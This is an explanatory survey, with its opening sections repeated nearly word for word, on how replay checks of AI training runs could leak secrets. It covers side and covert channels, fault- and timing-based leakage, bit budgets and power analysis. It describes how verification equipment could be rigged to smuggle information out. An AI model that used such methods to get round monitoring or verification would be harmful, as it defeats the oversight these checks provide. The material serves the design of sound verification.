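# Side channels and residual leakage from replay equipment and verification verdicts

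## What a replay check is, and how it can leak

A replay check tests whether an AI developer has told the truth about how it trained a model. The developer (the prover) keeps a record of the training run. An inspector (the verifier) later picks a short stretch of the run, and computers in an isolated room repeat it from the same starting point on the same data. If the replayed result is close enough to the recorded one, the computers send out a "pass". The method suits parties that distrust each other, such as a company and its regulator or two rival states, because the verifier gets an answer without receiving the model, the data or the code.

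All of this works only if nothing but the answer leaves the room. Computers that work on a secret also draw power, give off radio waves and take time, and each of these can vary with the secret. An unintended signal of this sort is a side channel. If one replay takes twice as long as another with the same number of steps on the same machines, someone timing them from outside the room learns something about the relative size of the two models. A covert channel is a path used to leak information deliberately. A computer supplied by the verifier could be programmed to return a wrong result whenever some secret fact holds, and the verifier would learn that fact from the failed check.

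Nobody appears to have published an attack of either kind on a replay facility, real or mock. The evidence on how much such a facility could leak therefore comes from related settings, such as laboratory measurements of graphics processors and the sealed instruments physicists designed for inspecting nuclear warheads. Some of this evidence applies to replay facilities better than the rest.

### Why anyone would check a training run

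*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the protocol that later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.) Shavit supposes that governments may want to limit large-scale training, and that rivals would accept such limits only if they could check each other. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the facility is hard to hide. What the facility is doing is much easier to hide, because training a model for criminal use takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit, and the two differ at most in code and data.

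The rules he has in mind include a cap on total computation, a ban on certain training data (such as code for cyberattacks), a limit on the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and a ceiling on benchmark scores. To check any of them, a verifier has to know what went into the training run, which is what the developer least wants to show.

Shavit gives four reasons why rerunning the whole of training won't work as a check. The prover would refuse to hand over the material, the rerun would take as much compute as the original, hardware noise would keep it from matching exactly, and a prover might construct a fake record that ends at the right weights. His solution adapts "proof of learning", a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let a model's owner prove they had trained it. The verifier reruns only a few short segments, which the prover cannot predict. This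 is enough against what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party that would break the rule only if it could still appear compliant.

### One check, step by step

1. While the model trains, firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that sits in the chip's memory. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts; a large model spreads them over many chips.) The prover keeps this snapshot. The firmware also computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

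2. The prover assembles a training transcript. It contains the settings and code, the batches of training data in order, and full checkpoints of the weights every k steps: W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on. The verifier receives hashes of all this. They are the prover's commitment, which fixes the declaration without showing it.

3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, reads off their hashes and chooses which segments of the transcript to test. This is the challenge. For a projected run of about 10²⁵ operations by a prover who owns 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, if each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average.

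4. The chosen segment goes into what Shavit calls a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no connection to the outside and no persistent storage. The verifier brings the hashes and the prover brings the actual weights, data and settings. The cluster hashes the prover's material and confirms that it matches.

5. The cluster starts from checkpoint Wᵢ, carries out k training steps on the declared data, and arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.

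6. It then applies a tolerance test: the replay passes if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε, that is, if the distance between declared and replayed weights stays below a small threshold ε. The threshold has to allow for the rounding differences that build up between two honest runs. In the confidential version of the protocol, the cluster compares the slice of the replayed weights that corresponds to the snapshot from the inspected chip.

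7. The cluster releases the verdict, "passed" or "failed". A failure starts an investigation.

To apply the tolerance test, the cluster needs the declared weights themselves, unencrypted, because two nearly equal sets of weights have completely different hashes. It also needs the replayed weights, the data and the code, so everything the prover wants to protect is in its memory for as long as the replay lasts.

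Cryptography offers a way around this in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the prover could compute it on its own machines. Shavit judged such proofs far too inefficient for long sequences of training steps on models with billions of parameters, but they have improved since. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a system that proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single graphics processor. One pass is only part of a training step, and Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback for when they mature, so for now the proposals still need a room for the replay equipment.

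Shavit concludes that the prover has disclosed no sensitive information by the end of the procedure. I think this holds only if the verifier learns nothing beyond the verdict and the cluster cannot communicate with the outside world. The protocol itself gives reason to doubt the first condition. Before the challenge, the prover may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints, which are computed from secret weights, so that the verifier can decide where to look. (Shavit suggests a zero-knowledge proof that each stated distance is correct, which would protect the weights but still reveal the distance.) After a pass, the verifier can have the cluster measure other things about the verified transcript, such as benchmark scores or properties of the data, and each measurement discloses more information. For the second condition, Shavit would have the prover verify that the cluster cannot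 communicate, with a trusted third party or the two sides together looking after it, but side channels make this difficult to verify.

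## What a replay check is, and how it can leak

A replay check tests whether an AI developer has told the truth about how it trained a model. The developer (the prover) keeps a record of the training run. An inspecting party (the verifier) later picks a short stretch of that record, and computers in an isolated room run it again from the same starting point on the same data. If the replayed result comes close enough to the recorded one, the room releases a "pass". The method suits parties that distrust each other, such as a company and its regulator or two rival states, because the verifier gets an answer without getting the model, the data or the code.

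All of this works only if the answer is the only thing that leaves the room. Computers that work on a secret also draw power, give off radio waves and take time, and each of these can vary with the secret. Such an unintended signal is called a side channel. For example, if one replay takes twice as long as another with the same number of steps on the same machines, someone timing them from outside the room learns something about the relative size of the two models. A covert channel is a path used deliberately to send information that should not be sent. For example, a computer that the verifier supplied could be rigged to return a wrong result whenever some secret fact holds, and the verifier would learn that fact from the failed check.

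Nobody appears to have published an attack of either kind on a replay facility, real or mock, so the evidence on how much one could leak comes from related settings, such as laboratory measurements of graphics processors and the sealed instruments that physicists designed for inspecting nuclear warheads. Some of this evidence applies to replay facilities better than the rest.

### Why anyone would check a training run

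Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, developed the protocol that later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.) His premise is that governments may want to limit large-scale training, and that rivals may accept such limits only if they can check each other. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the facility is hard to hide. Its purpose is much easier to hide, because training a model for criminal use takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit and differs at most in code and data.

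The rules he has in mind include a cap on total computation, a ban on certain training data (such as code for cyberattacks), a limit on the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and a ceiling on benchmark scores. To check any of them, a verifier has to know what went into the training run, which is what the developer least wants to reveal.

Shavit gives four reasons why rerunning the whole of training won't work as a check. The prover would refuse to hand over the material, the rerun would take as much compute as the original, hardware noise would keep it from matching exactly, and a prover might construct a fake record that ends at the right weights. His solution adapts "proof of learning", a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let a model's owner prove they had trained it. The verifier reruns only a few short segments, which it chooses itself. These spot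 checks can be enough against what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party willing to break the rule only if it can still appear compliant.

### One check, step by step

1. While the model trains, firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that sits in the chip's memory. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts; a large model spreads them over many chips.) The prover keeps this snapshot. The firmware also computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

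2. The prover assembles a training transcript. It contains the settings and code, the batches of training data in order, and full checkpoints of the weights every k steps: W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on. The verifier receives hashes of all this. They are the prover's commitment, which fixes the declaration without showing it.

3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, reads off their hashes and chooses which segments of the transcript to test. This is the challenge. For a projected run of about 10²⁵ operations by a prover who owns 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, if each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average.

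4. The chosen segment goes into what Shavit calls a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no connection to the outside and no persistent storage. The verifier brings the hashes and the prover brings the actual weights, data and settings. The cluster hashes the prover's material and confirms that it matches.

5. The cluster starts from checkpoint Wᵢ, carries out k training steps on the declared data, and arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.

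6. It then applies a tolerance test: the replay passes if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε, that is, if the distance between declared and replayed weights stays below a small threshold ε. The threshold has to allow for the rounding differences that build up between two honest runs. In the confidential version of the protocol, the cluster compares the slice of the replayed weights that corresponds to the snapshot from the inspected chip.

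7. The cluster releases the verdict, "passed" or "failed". A failure starts an investigation.

The tolerance test requires the cluster to have the declared weights unencrypted. Two nearly equal sets of weights have completely different hashes, so the cluster cannot tell from hashes alone how close the replayed weights are to the declared ones. It also needs the data and the code, so everything the prover wants to protect is in the cluster's memory for as long as the replay lasts.

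Cryptography could avoid this in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the prover could generate the proof on its own machines. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for long sequences of training steps on models with billions of parameters. They have improved since. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, cites a system that proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single graphics processor. One pass is only part of a training step, and Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback for when they mature. For now, the proposals still need a room for the replay equipment.

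Shavit concludes that the prover has disclosed no sensitive information by the end of the procedure. That holds only if the verifier gets nothing beyond the verdict, and the protocol gives some reason to doubt this. Before the challenge, the prover may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints, which are computed from secret weights, so that the verifier can decide where to look. (Shavit suggests a zero-knowledge proof that each stated distance is correct, which would protect the weights but still reveal the distance.) After a pass, the verifier can have the cluster measure other things about the transcript, such as benchmark scores or properties of the data, and each measurement releases more information. The conclusion also requires a cluster that cannot communicate with the outside world. Shavit would have the prover verify this, with a trusted third party or the two sides together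 looking after the machines, but side channels make it hard to verify.

### Zero-knowledge in principle

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that rerunning parts of a workload is zero-knowledge in principle, since the data center that does it could report only whether the declaration was correct. In practice, both sides must trust that data center not to leak, which "could require new AI hardware or very strict security measures". They consider mutually trusted computing infrastructure hard to achieve, rate the feasibility of partial rerunning as medium, and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. They base these judgements on a literature review and conversations with experts, and did not measure leakage. They also consider the method's need for access to code a major downside, however secure the access.

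The proposals of 2025 and 2026 keep the steps of Shavit's protocol and differ mostly on who should own and guard the room. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues want states to build a "mutually verified data center" for privacy-preserving computations. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years with serious effort. They call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because what a state shows to prove its compliance may make it less secure.

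*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, would let much information into the trusted cluster but only a little out, such as a finding of compliance. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers so that it can trust the result, while the prover controls the space around them, watches the operators and limits what goes out. In Cankaya's scheme, each side brings machines that it trusts instead of sharing hardware, and the facility releases a verdict only when the machines agree. The scheme also replaces weight snapshots with hashes of all the traffic in and out of the prover's servers, logged by devices on the network cables. The facility can then check everyday use of a model as well as its training, so more kinds of secret pass through it.

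### What the prover stands to lose

Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal what it can. It would want six kinds of secret, for different reasons.

- Weights are the finished product. Whoever holds them has the result of the whole training run without paying for it, and Shavit points out that anyone with a copy can run the model on consumer hardware and copy it again undetectably.
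- Training data can be private, or expensive to collect and clean. Its mixture also shows what the developer wanted the model to be good at.
- Architecture, meaning the number of layers and the way they connect, tells a rival which design worked. It is difficult to hide even with cryptography: Cankaya notes that standard zero-knowledge systems for machine learning conceal the weights but need the architecture to be public, because it determines the shape of the proof.
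- Training settings, such as the learning rate and its schedule, may amount to a page of numbers. A developer may have paid for many failed runs to find them.
- Code contains the developer's own methods, and Scher and Thiergart treat it as the most delicate item because it gives away so much of the rest.
- Customer data enters when the facility checks how people use a model. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will be among the users, and a foreign government would want their questions and answers as plain intelligence, whatever it thought of the AI.

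Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, information of this kind could be as sensitive for a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker and colleagues mention. But a training recipe loses much of its value once a rival has it, while a missile base keeps most of its use after a rival learns its location.

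The secrets also differ in size. Shavit estimates that one checkpoint of the weights may take up terabytes. The settings fit in an email, and whether a dataset contains a particular source is a yes or a no. A leak too slow to carry the weights can therefore still reveal the settings or whether a source is in the dataset.

### Three places to listen from

The verifier's own hardware inside the room has the most direct access to the secrets. The verifier has good reason to insist on using it, since a prover who supplied the computers could make them pass anything. Baker and colleagues warn that devices from the other side could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose simple designs vetted by both sides, physical scans, dismantling a random sample, and hard limits on what the devices can transmit, but concede that all this would be challenging. Cankaya doubts that inspection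 can rule out hidden functions. He cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change added no circuitry and was almost invisible even under an electron microscope. If he is right, the prover should assume that the verifier's machines are hostile and focus on whether they can get a signal out.

A sensor outside the room has no access to the data and picks up only what the machines give off. Baker and colleagues single out wires and electromagnetic waves. The prover's guards in the outer room could block the waves, perhaps with a large Faraday cage (a conducting enclosure that stops radio signals), and could search operators for storage devices as they leave. Baker and colleagues admit that someone might still bribe a guard, but say a prover already runs that risk in its own data centers. That comparison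 is fair for guards but understates the change in hardware, because a prover's ordinary data center does not contain computers from a rival state that could be signalling to the sensor.

How close a sensor can get to the room depends on where the room is. Cankaya puts it on the prover's premises, where the verifier has few opportunities to install anything. Shavit allows for a neutral site, where both sides' agencies would have a chance to place sensors nearby. In either case, electric power has to come in from outside the room, and Cankaya lists supplying it securely as an unsolved problem.

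Inspectors may also bring sensors by agreement. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions of the prover's chips, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. Scher and Thiergart describe recording a chip's power draw during an approved job and later watching for departures from it. Any sensor accurate enough for these checks picks up information about the workload, so the prover has to consider what it could reveal beyond what the check needs.

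Finally, information can leak through the official outputs, which requires no equipment. These outputs include the verdict, any distances or test scores that come with it, the time of its release, and the absence of a verdict when something goes wrong. Baker and colleagues argue that a bare pass or fail leaves the verifier "little bandwidth to extract information". They add that a prover who knows which tests the verifier will run can work out much of the expected output in advance, and so can check the content of what leaves as well as its quantity. But an honest verifier benefits from keeping its tests secret. Shavit wants verifiers to build up undisclosed methods for spotting fake transcripts, as nuclear inspectors do, and Baker and colleagues accept that a prover who sees the tests can cheat on them more easily. A stricter check on the outputs therefore makes it harder for the verifier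 to detect violations.

### Why a few bits can matter

Cankaya sets a looser standard for leaks that help the prover. A prover who secretly runs forbidden work on monitored servers must get the results past the verifier's network monitors, for example through a radio signal or the power line. The results are useful only if they get out fast enough, so Cankaya thinks it is enough to keep hidden channels at the prover's servers below kilobits per second, which he considers much more achievable than zero leakage. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 250 years to transmit.

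That reasoning is much stronger for hidden training than for hidden use of a finished model. The same kilobit per second carries about 125 characters of plain text each second, which is faster than anyone reads, so the limit would hardly hinder a prover who wanted answers to a few valuable questions. Cankaya leaves open how much forbidden work is practical at a given rate.

The devices inside the replay facility belong partly to the verifier, are programmable, and work on weights, training data and customer data. Cankaya writes that there "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential", and he sees practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier. He gives no example, but a programmable device could search the data and send only the result, whereas a sensor outside can only pick up what the hardware emits. One bit can reveal whether the training set contains documents from a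 certain agency, or whether a certain ministry uses the model, and three bits can place the model's size in one of eight ranges. A handful of bits is useless to someone trying to steal the weights. The strict standard is therefore right for secrets that fit into a short answer, but much too strict if the only worry is theft of the model.

A strict standard is at least easier to enforce here than in a whole data center, since the facility could be as small as three server racks. Cankaya also points out that putting a facility in each data center keeps secret data from travelling, but every additional facility is another place that can fail.

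Cankaya's standard of near-zero leakage applies only to information beyond the verdicts that both sides have agreed to release. By his own sampling table, a verifier needs about 3,000 clean checks, and therefore 3,000 verdicts, to be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the declared work is false. A verifier's machine can also leak one bit by faking a malfunction to block a verdict, and nothing about the event distinguishes it from a real breakdown. Cankaya would have the two sides agree beforehand on how many faults to accept before anyone becomes suspicious. If they set the number low, ordinary hardware trouble will raise suspicion, and if they set it high, the verifier can leak information slowly while staying within the limit. He does not propose a number, and he lists as an open question how much total leakage the two sides should accept from failures and retries.

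## How many bits can get out: the limits from information theory

A leakage budget is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets upper limits on how many bits can pass from a secret to an observer, regardless of the observer's skill or computing power. Two governments can calculate many of these limits from a replay facility's design before it is built. The limits are a poor guide to harm, though, because the same number of bits can be worthless to one attacker and decisive for another.

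### Counting the possible answers

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit. If the facility sometimes releases nothing, because its machines disagree or one breaks down, the silence is a third value and the limit rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A series of n answers has at most kⁿ possible outcomes, so it carries at most n log₂ k bits, even if the verifier picks each challenge after seeing the previous answer.

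An answer with k possible values multiplies a verifier's chance of guessing any secret by at most k, so a pass or fail at most doubles it. Suppose that a verifier who has the answer can guess some secret with probability P. A verifier without the answer could pick one of the k values at random and proceed as if the facility had released it. It would pick the right value one time in k, so it could already have guessed the secret with probability at least P/k.

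*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an auditing tool with a limit of this kind. A language model inspects private files inside protected hardware and answers an outside verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, so the suggested budget of 40 questions caps a session at 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit encryption key, which is true within one session. But he also points out that L yes-or-no questions can extract an L-bit secret, so an attacker could read out the key over seven sessions unless the cap applies across sessions.

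A verdict carries a full bit only when pass and fail are equally likely. If 99% of checks pass, a pass carries about 0.014 bits and a fail about 6.6. The average is 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.08 bits per verdict, so 3,000 verdicts carry about 240 bits. The prover would be unwise to rely on 240 bits as a limit, because a verifier who repeats and adjusts its checks may find ones that fail about half the time.

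### How many answers an honest verifier needs

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier picks records at random, each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. All n checks miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the formula gives 95.03%, which is the source of the 3,000 checks in Cankaya's table. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for devices that hash all of a data center's network traffic, uses 3,200 checks for 96%. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a large data center needs no more checks than a small one.

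With pass or fail answers, 3,000 checks release at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is as much as a short paragraph of text. Finding rarer violations takes proportionally more checks. A 1% rate of false records can be found with 95% probability in 300 checks, but a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000. Increasing confidence takes fewer additional checks, since going from 3,000 to 10,000 raises the chance of finding a 0.1% rate from 95% to 99.995%.

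The formula holds only if a check always recognises a false record, and it is useful only if honest records nearly always pass. If hardware trouble made 1% of honest records fail, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 such failures, and the three failures from false records would be hard to tell apart from them.

The facility could run all 3,000 checks and release one "pass" if everything matched, which would cut the limit from 3,000 bits to one and give the verifier the same confidence. If a check failed, the verifier would not know which record was responsible, and it could no longer adjust its challenges as the checks proceed. But Cankaya wants to go well beyond the statistical minimum and expects automated screening of millions of workloads a day. One verdict for each of a million workloads a day would release up to 125 kilobytes daily, or about 45 megabytes a year.

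### The moment of release

If the verifier can distinguish m possible arrival times for an answer, the limit rises by log₂ m bits. Suppose a verdict can arrive at any time within an hour and the verifier's clock reads to the second. Then m is 3,600, and the timing can carry 11.8 bits on top of the one bit in the verdict.

Rowstron's measurements show that the risk is realistic. His tool took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer six simple questions about its own code, and the times generally rose with the number of requests the model made to the private files. Measured to the nearest second, a time in that range can take 111 values and so carry up to 6.8 bits, compared with two bits for the answer itself. He suggests making every response take the same time, such as 20 minutes, which would reduce m to one, but he did not build this.

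Cankaya and colleagues use the same method to estimate how much a prover could smuggle out of its own data center. They consider a device that releases network packets in batches every 10 milliseconds. A batch can contain up to about 625,000 packets, so the number of packets in it can carry about 19 bits. They also consider a prover that fakes breakdowns partway through a model's replies. If a reply can run to 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), the point where it breaks off can carry up to 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 processors would have roughly 96 genuine failures a day, and a prover that faked failures at the same rate could send about a kilobit a day.

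This affects how many faults a replay facility can allow. A faked malfunction carries more than the one bit that Cankaya counts if the verifier's machine can choose which check to spoil. One fault in a series of 3,000 checks can fall in 3,000 places, so it can carry 11.6 bits. Three faults can fall in about 4.5 billion ways, so they can carry 32 bits. The machine can leak this much only if the same secret is available to it in every check and it can identify the current check. Wiping its memory between checks would not necessarily prevent this, because the next check may load the same weights and the verifier could include the check's number in the challenge.

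### The limit on a physical signal

Power draw and radio emission vary continuously, so nobody can simply count their possible values. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits the rate instead:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the signal can use, in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power at the receiver divided by the noise power. A wider band lets the sender change the signal more often, and less noise lets the receiver tell more levels apart each time.

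*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works out the case of a power cable. Commercial filters for secure buildings block high frequencies on the cable, but they typically let through a band several kilohertz wide, because a filter that cuts off too close to the mains frequency wastes power. If the bandwidth B is 10,000 hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, SNR is 1 and C is 10,000 × log₂ 2, or 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise (20 decibels), C is 10,000 × log₂ 101, or about 66,600 bits per second. MIRI counts 64 such cables for a unit of eight server racks. A replay room of three racks with as many cables per rack would have 24, which could together carry up to 1.6 megabits per second at the higher signal strength.

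When the signal is much weaker than the noise, C is roughly 1.44 × B × SNR, so the limit shrinks in proportion to the signal but never reaches zero. MIRI calculates that limiting a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second takes an SNR of −62 decibels, meaning a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. That is tight enough for the prover's own servers, but in a replay room one kilobit per second would add up to nearly 11 megabytes a day. Limiting the same band to one bit a day would take an SNR of about −141 decibels, which is 86 million times lower. Cankaya and colleagues think that making it impossible to smuggle even single bits out of a data center is "likely futile".

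The theorem is a mathematical result, but B and SNR are estimates for a particular room. An attacker with a better antenna or a closer position has a higher SNR, so the limit depends on the attacker's equipment and position but not on its skill at coding and computing. A limit on total leakage also has to add up every path. MIRI's list includes radio, light, sound, power lines, cooling water and people carrying things in and out. MIRI, which spent three weeks on the survey, claims that the list is complete but invites readers to find gaps. The limit for each path assumes a transmitter that uses its band perfectly, so a chip that emits signals by accident will usually reveal far less.

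### How long each secret would take

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights is 560 gigabits. MIRI points out that this would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. A leak of only one bit per second releases 324 kilobytes in a month, enough for a settings file or many encryption keys. The table gives the shortest time in which various channels could carry three secrets. "Settings" stands for one page of text, or 24,000 bits.

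| Channel | 256-bit key | Settings | Weights of the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pass or fail verdicts a year | 1 month | 8 years | 187 million years |
| A million verdicts a day | 22 seconds | 35 minutes | 1,500 years |
| A leak of 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 18,000 years |
| A leak of 5 kilobits per second | under a second | 5 seconds | 3.5 years |
| One power cable, 10 kilohertz at 20 decibels | under a second | under a second | 97 days |
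| 24 such cables | under a second | under a second | 4 days |

Pass or fail answers cannot carry the weights of a large model at any plausible rate, so only a physical channel could. The settings are much harder to protect, because every channel here except a small number of verdicts could carry them within hours. A channel can also leak a secret only while the secret is in the room. If a facility handles a given model for one hour a month, a leak of 5 kilobits per second carries only 18 megabits a month, and leaking the weights would take about 2,600 years.

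Small leaks add up when the volume of work is large. Cankaya and colleagues consider replay checks on the text that a model produces. A check that tolerates rounding differences lets the prover hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls all the text and the cluster runs at full capacity.

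### Why the same number of bits can do different amounts of harm

The times in the table apply to an attacker who starts from nothing. Many developers start from a public model and train it further, so a rival needs only the changes. If the changes to the 70-billion-parameter model fit into 100 million 8-bit numbers, transferring them at 5 kilobits per second would take less than two days instead of three and a half years. A list of plausible settings also reduces the number of bits needed. For example, a verifier that has narrowed the learning rate down to eight values needs only three more bits to identify it.

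Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, show that the harm from a leak also depends on the attacker's goal. In their example, a system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a fault leaks 10 bits by revealing the password of one user, picked at random. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of guessing it rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an attacker who wants any one account, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so a measure based on the ratio is the same in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the chances before and after the leak.

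An average over many cases can hide a serious leak. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a set of lecture slides, gives an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two programs handle a random 256-bit key. Program A prints the whole key if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 33 bits. Shannon's measure, the average reduction in uncertainty, is 32.2 bits for A and 33 for B, even though A reveals the entire key one time in eight and B always leaves 223 bits to guess.

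In 2009 Smith proposed a measure, min-entropy leakage, that separates the two. Let V be the probability that the attacker guesses the secret in one try before seeing the output, and V′ the average probability afterwards. The leakage is log₂(V′/V), which is 253 bits for program A and 33 for program B. For a replay verdict, suppose all secrets are equally likely and one in a hundred would make the check fail. Shannon's average is then the 0.08 bits calculated above, but the min-entropy leakage is one bit, because the verdict doubles the chance of a correct guess.

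This is the worst case that the counting argument allows, so log₂ k is the figure to use in a leakage budget. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that the largest min-entropy leakage a system can have, over everything an attacker might know beforehand, also limits the leakage to attackers who need only guess part of the secret, come close to it, or get it right within several tries. The limit therefore protects a prover who cannot tell what the verifier already knows, and it doesn't reduce accuracy, since the facility still releases true answers. But the limit weakens quickly as answers accumulate. After 20 verdicts the verifier's chance of guessing the secret may have grown about a million times, and after 256 the limit no longer rules out that the verifier has the whole key.

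A verifier's prior information may be wrong or out of date, and Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a version of min-entropy leakage that covers this case. A verifier may also learn about things it does not inspect. If it knows that a developer gets certain documents only by working for a certain agency, a check that finds the documents reveals that the developer has a contract with that agency. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. As Alvim and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard, because there is always some prior knowledge that, combined with the database's answers, reveals something more. Alvim and colleagues prove that this indirect leakage also stays within the limit for the system's answers, so one pass or fail can at most double the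 chance of guessing that the contract exists.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, replaces Dalenius's standard with one that a system can meet. A procedure that releases results from a set of records is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, an observer can hardly tell whether a given record is included, whatever else they know. Pass or fail verdicts that are always correct do not meet this definition, because if one record decides whether a check fails, removing it changes the probability of a "fail" from one to zero. The facility therefore has to add randomness to the verdicts.

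A verifier could make its verdicts differentially private by reporting the true verdict with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite one otherwise. At ε = 1 the verdict is right 73% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5%. Under the composition rule, when the same record affects several releases, their ε values add up. If one record affected all 3,000 verdicts and the total had to stay at 1, each verdict could have an ε of only 1/3,000 and would be right 50.008% of the time. A more refined rule lets the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases, but adds a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.01 for each of 3,000 verdicts, the total is then about 3.2 instead of 30, but each verdict is still right only 50.25% of the time.

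A single answer about the whole batch loses much less accuracy. The facility could count the failed checks, add a random number of typical size 1/ε, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. If each record affects only one check, it changes the count by at most one, and the alarm is ε-differentially private. At ε = 1, a threshold of 4 keeps false alarms below 1%. The verifier then needs about 9,500 checks instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing when 0.1% of the records are false. At ε = 0.1, it needs about 65,000. These figures again apply only if honest records always pass.

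A few times more replay may be worthwhile to protect a customer's conversation or a private document with differential privacy. The method does little to protect the weights, the architecture or the training settings, because every check on a model uses them and they are not single records that someone could remove from a batch. It also conflicts with any rule that forbids particular data, because hiding each record also hides a forbidden one. It therefore suits rules about proportions, such as a limit on the share of training done by reinforcement learning.

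## Laboratory measurements of GPU power draw and radio emission

Information theory limits how much a chip's power draw and radio emission could reveal, but measurements are needed to show how much they reveal in practice. Several research groups have placed probes and antennas near processors running neural networks. At very close range, they recovered individual weights, slowly and from small chips. From farther away, they identified a model's structure with much less effort. None of them measured a replay, so the relevance of their results depends on how closely a replay room would match their conditions.

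### Why power draw depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 charges a small piece of circuit, which draws current from the power supply, while a bit that keeps its value draws almost none. Each switch takes roughly ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance of that piece of circuit and V is the supply voltage. When a new number overwrites an old one in a register (a small store next to the arithmetic units), the energy rises with the number of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, replacing 01100101 with 01100010 flips the last three bits, a Hamming distance of three. When a number travels over shared wires, its Hamming weight, the number of ones in it, often predicts the energy better.

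Changing currents also produce magnetic fields, so a probe held over the chip picks up much the same information as a meter on its power supply. Unlike the meter, the probe lets an attacker target one part of the chip.

### How correlation power analysis finds a weight

Cryptographers developed correlation power analysis to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards. It also works on neural networks, because they multiply secret weights by inputs that the attacker may know.

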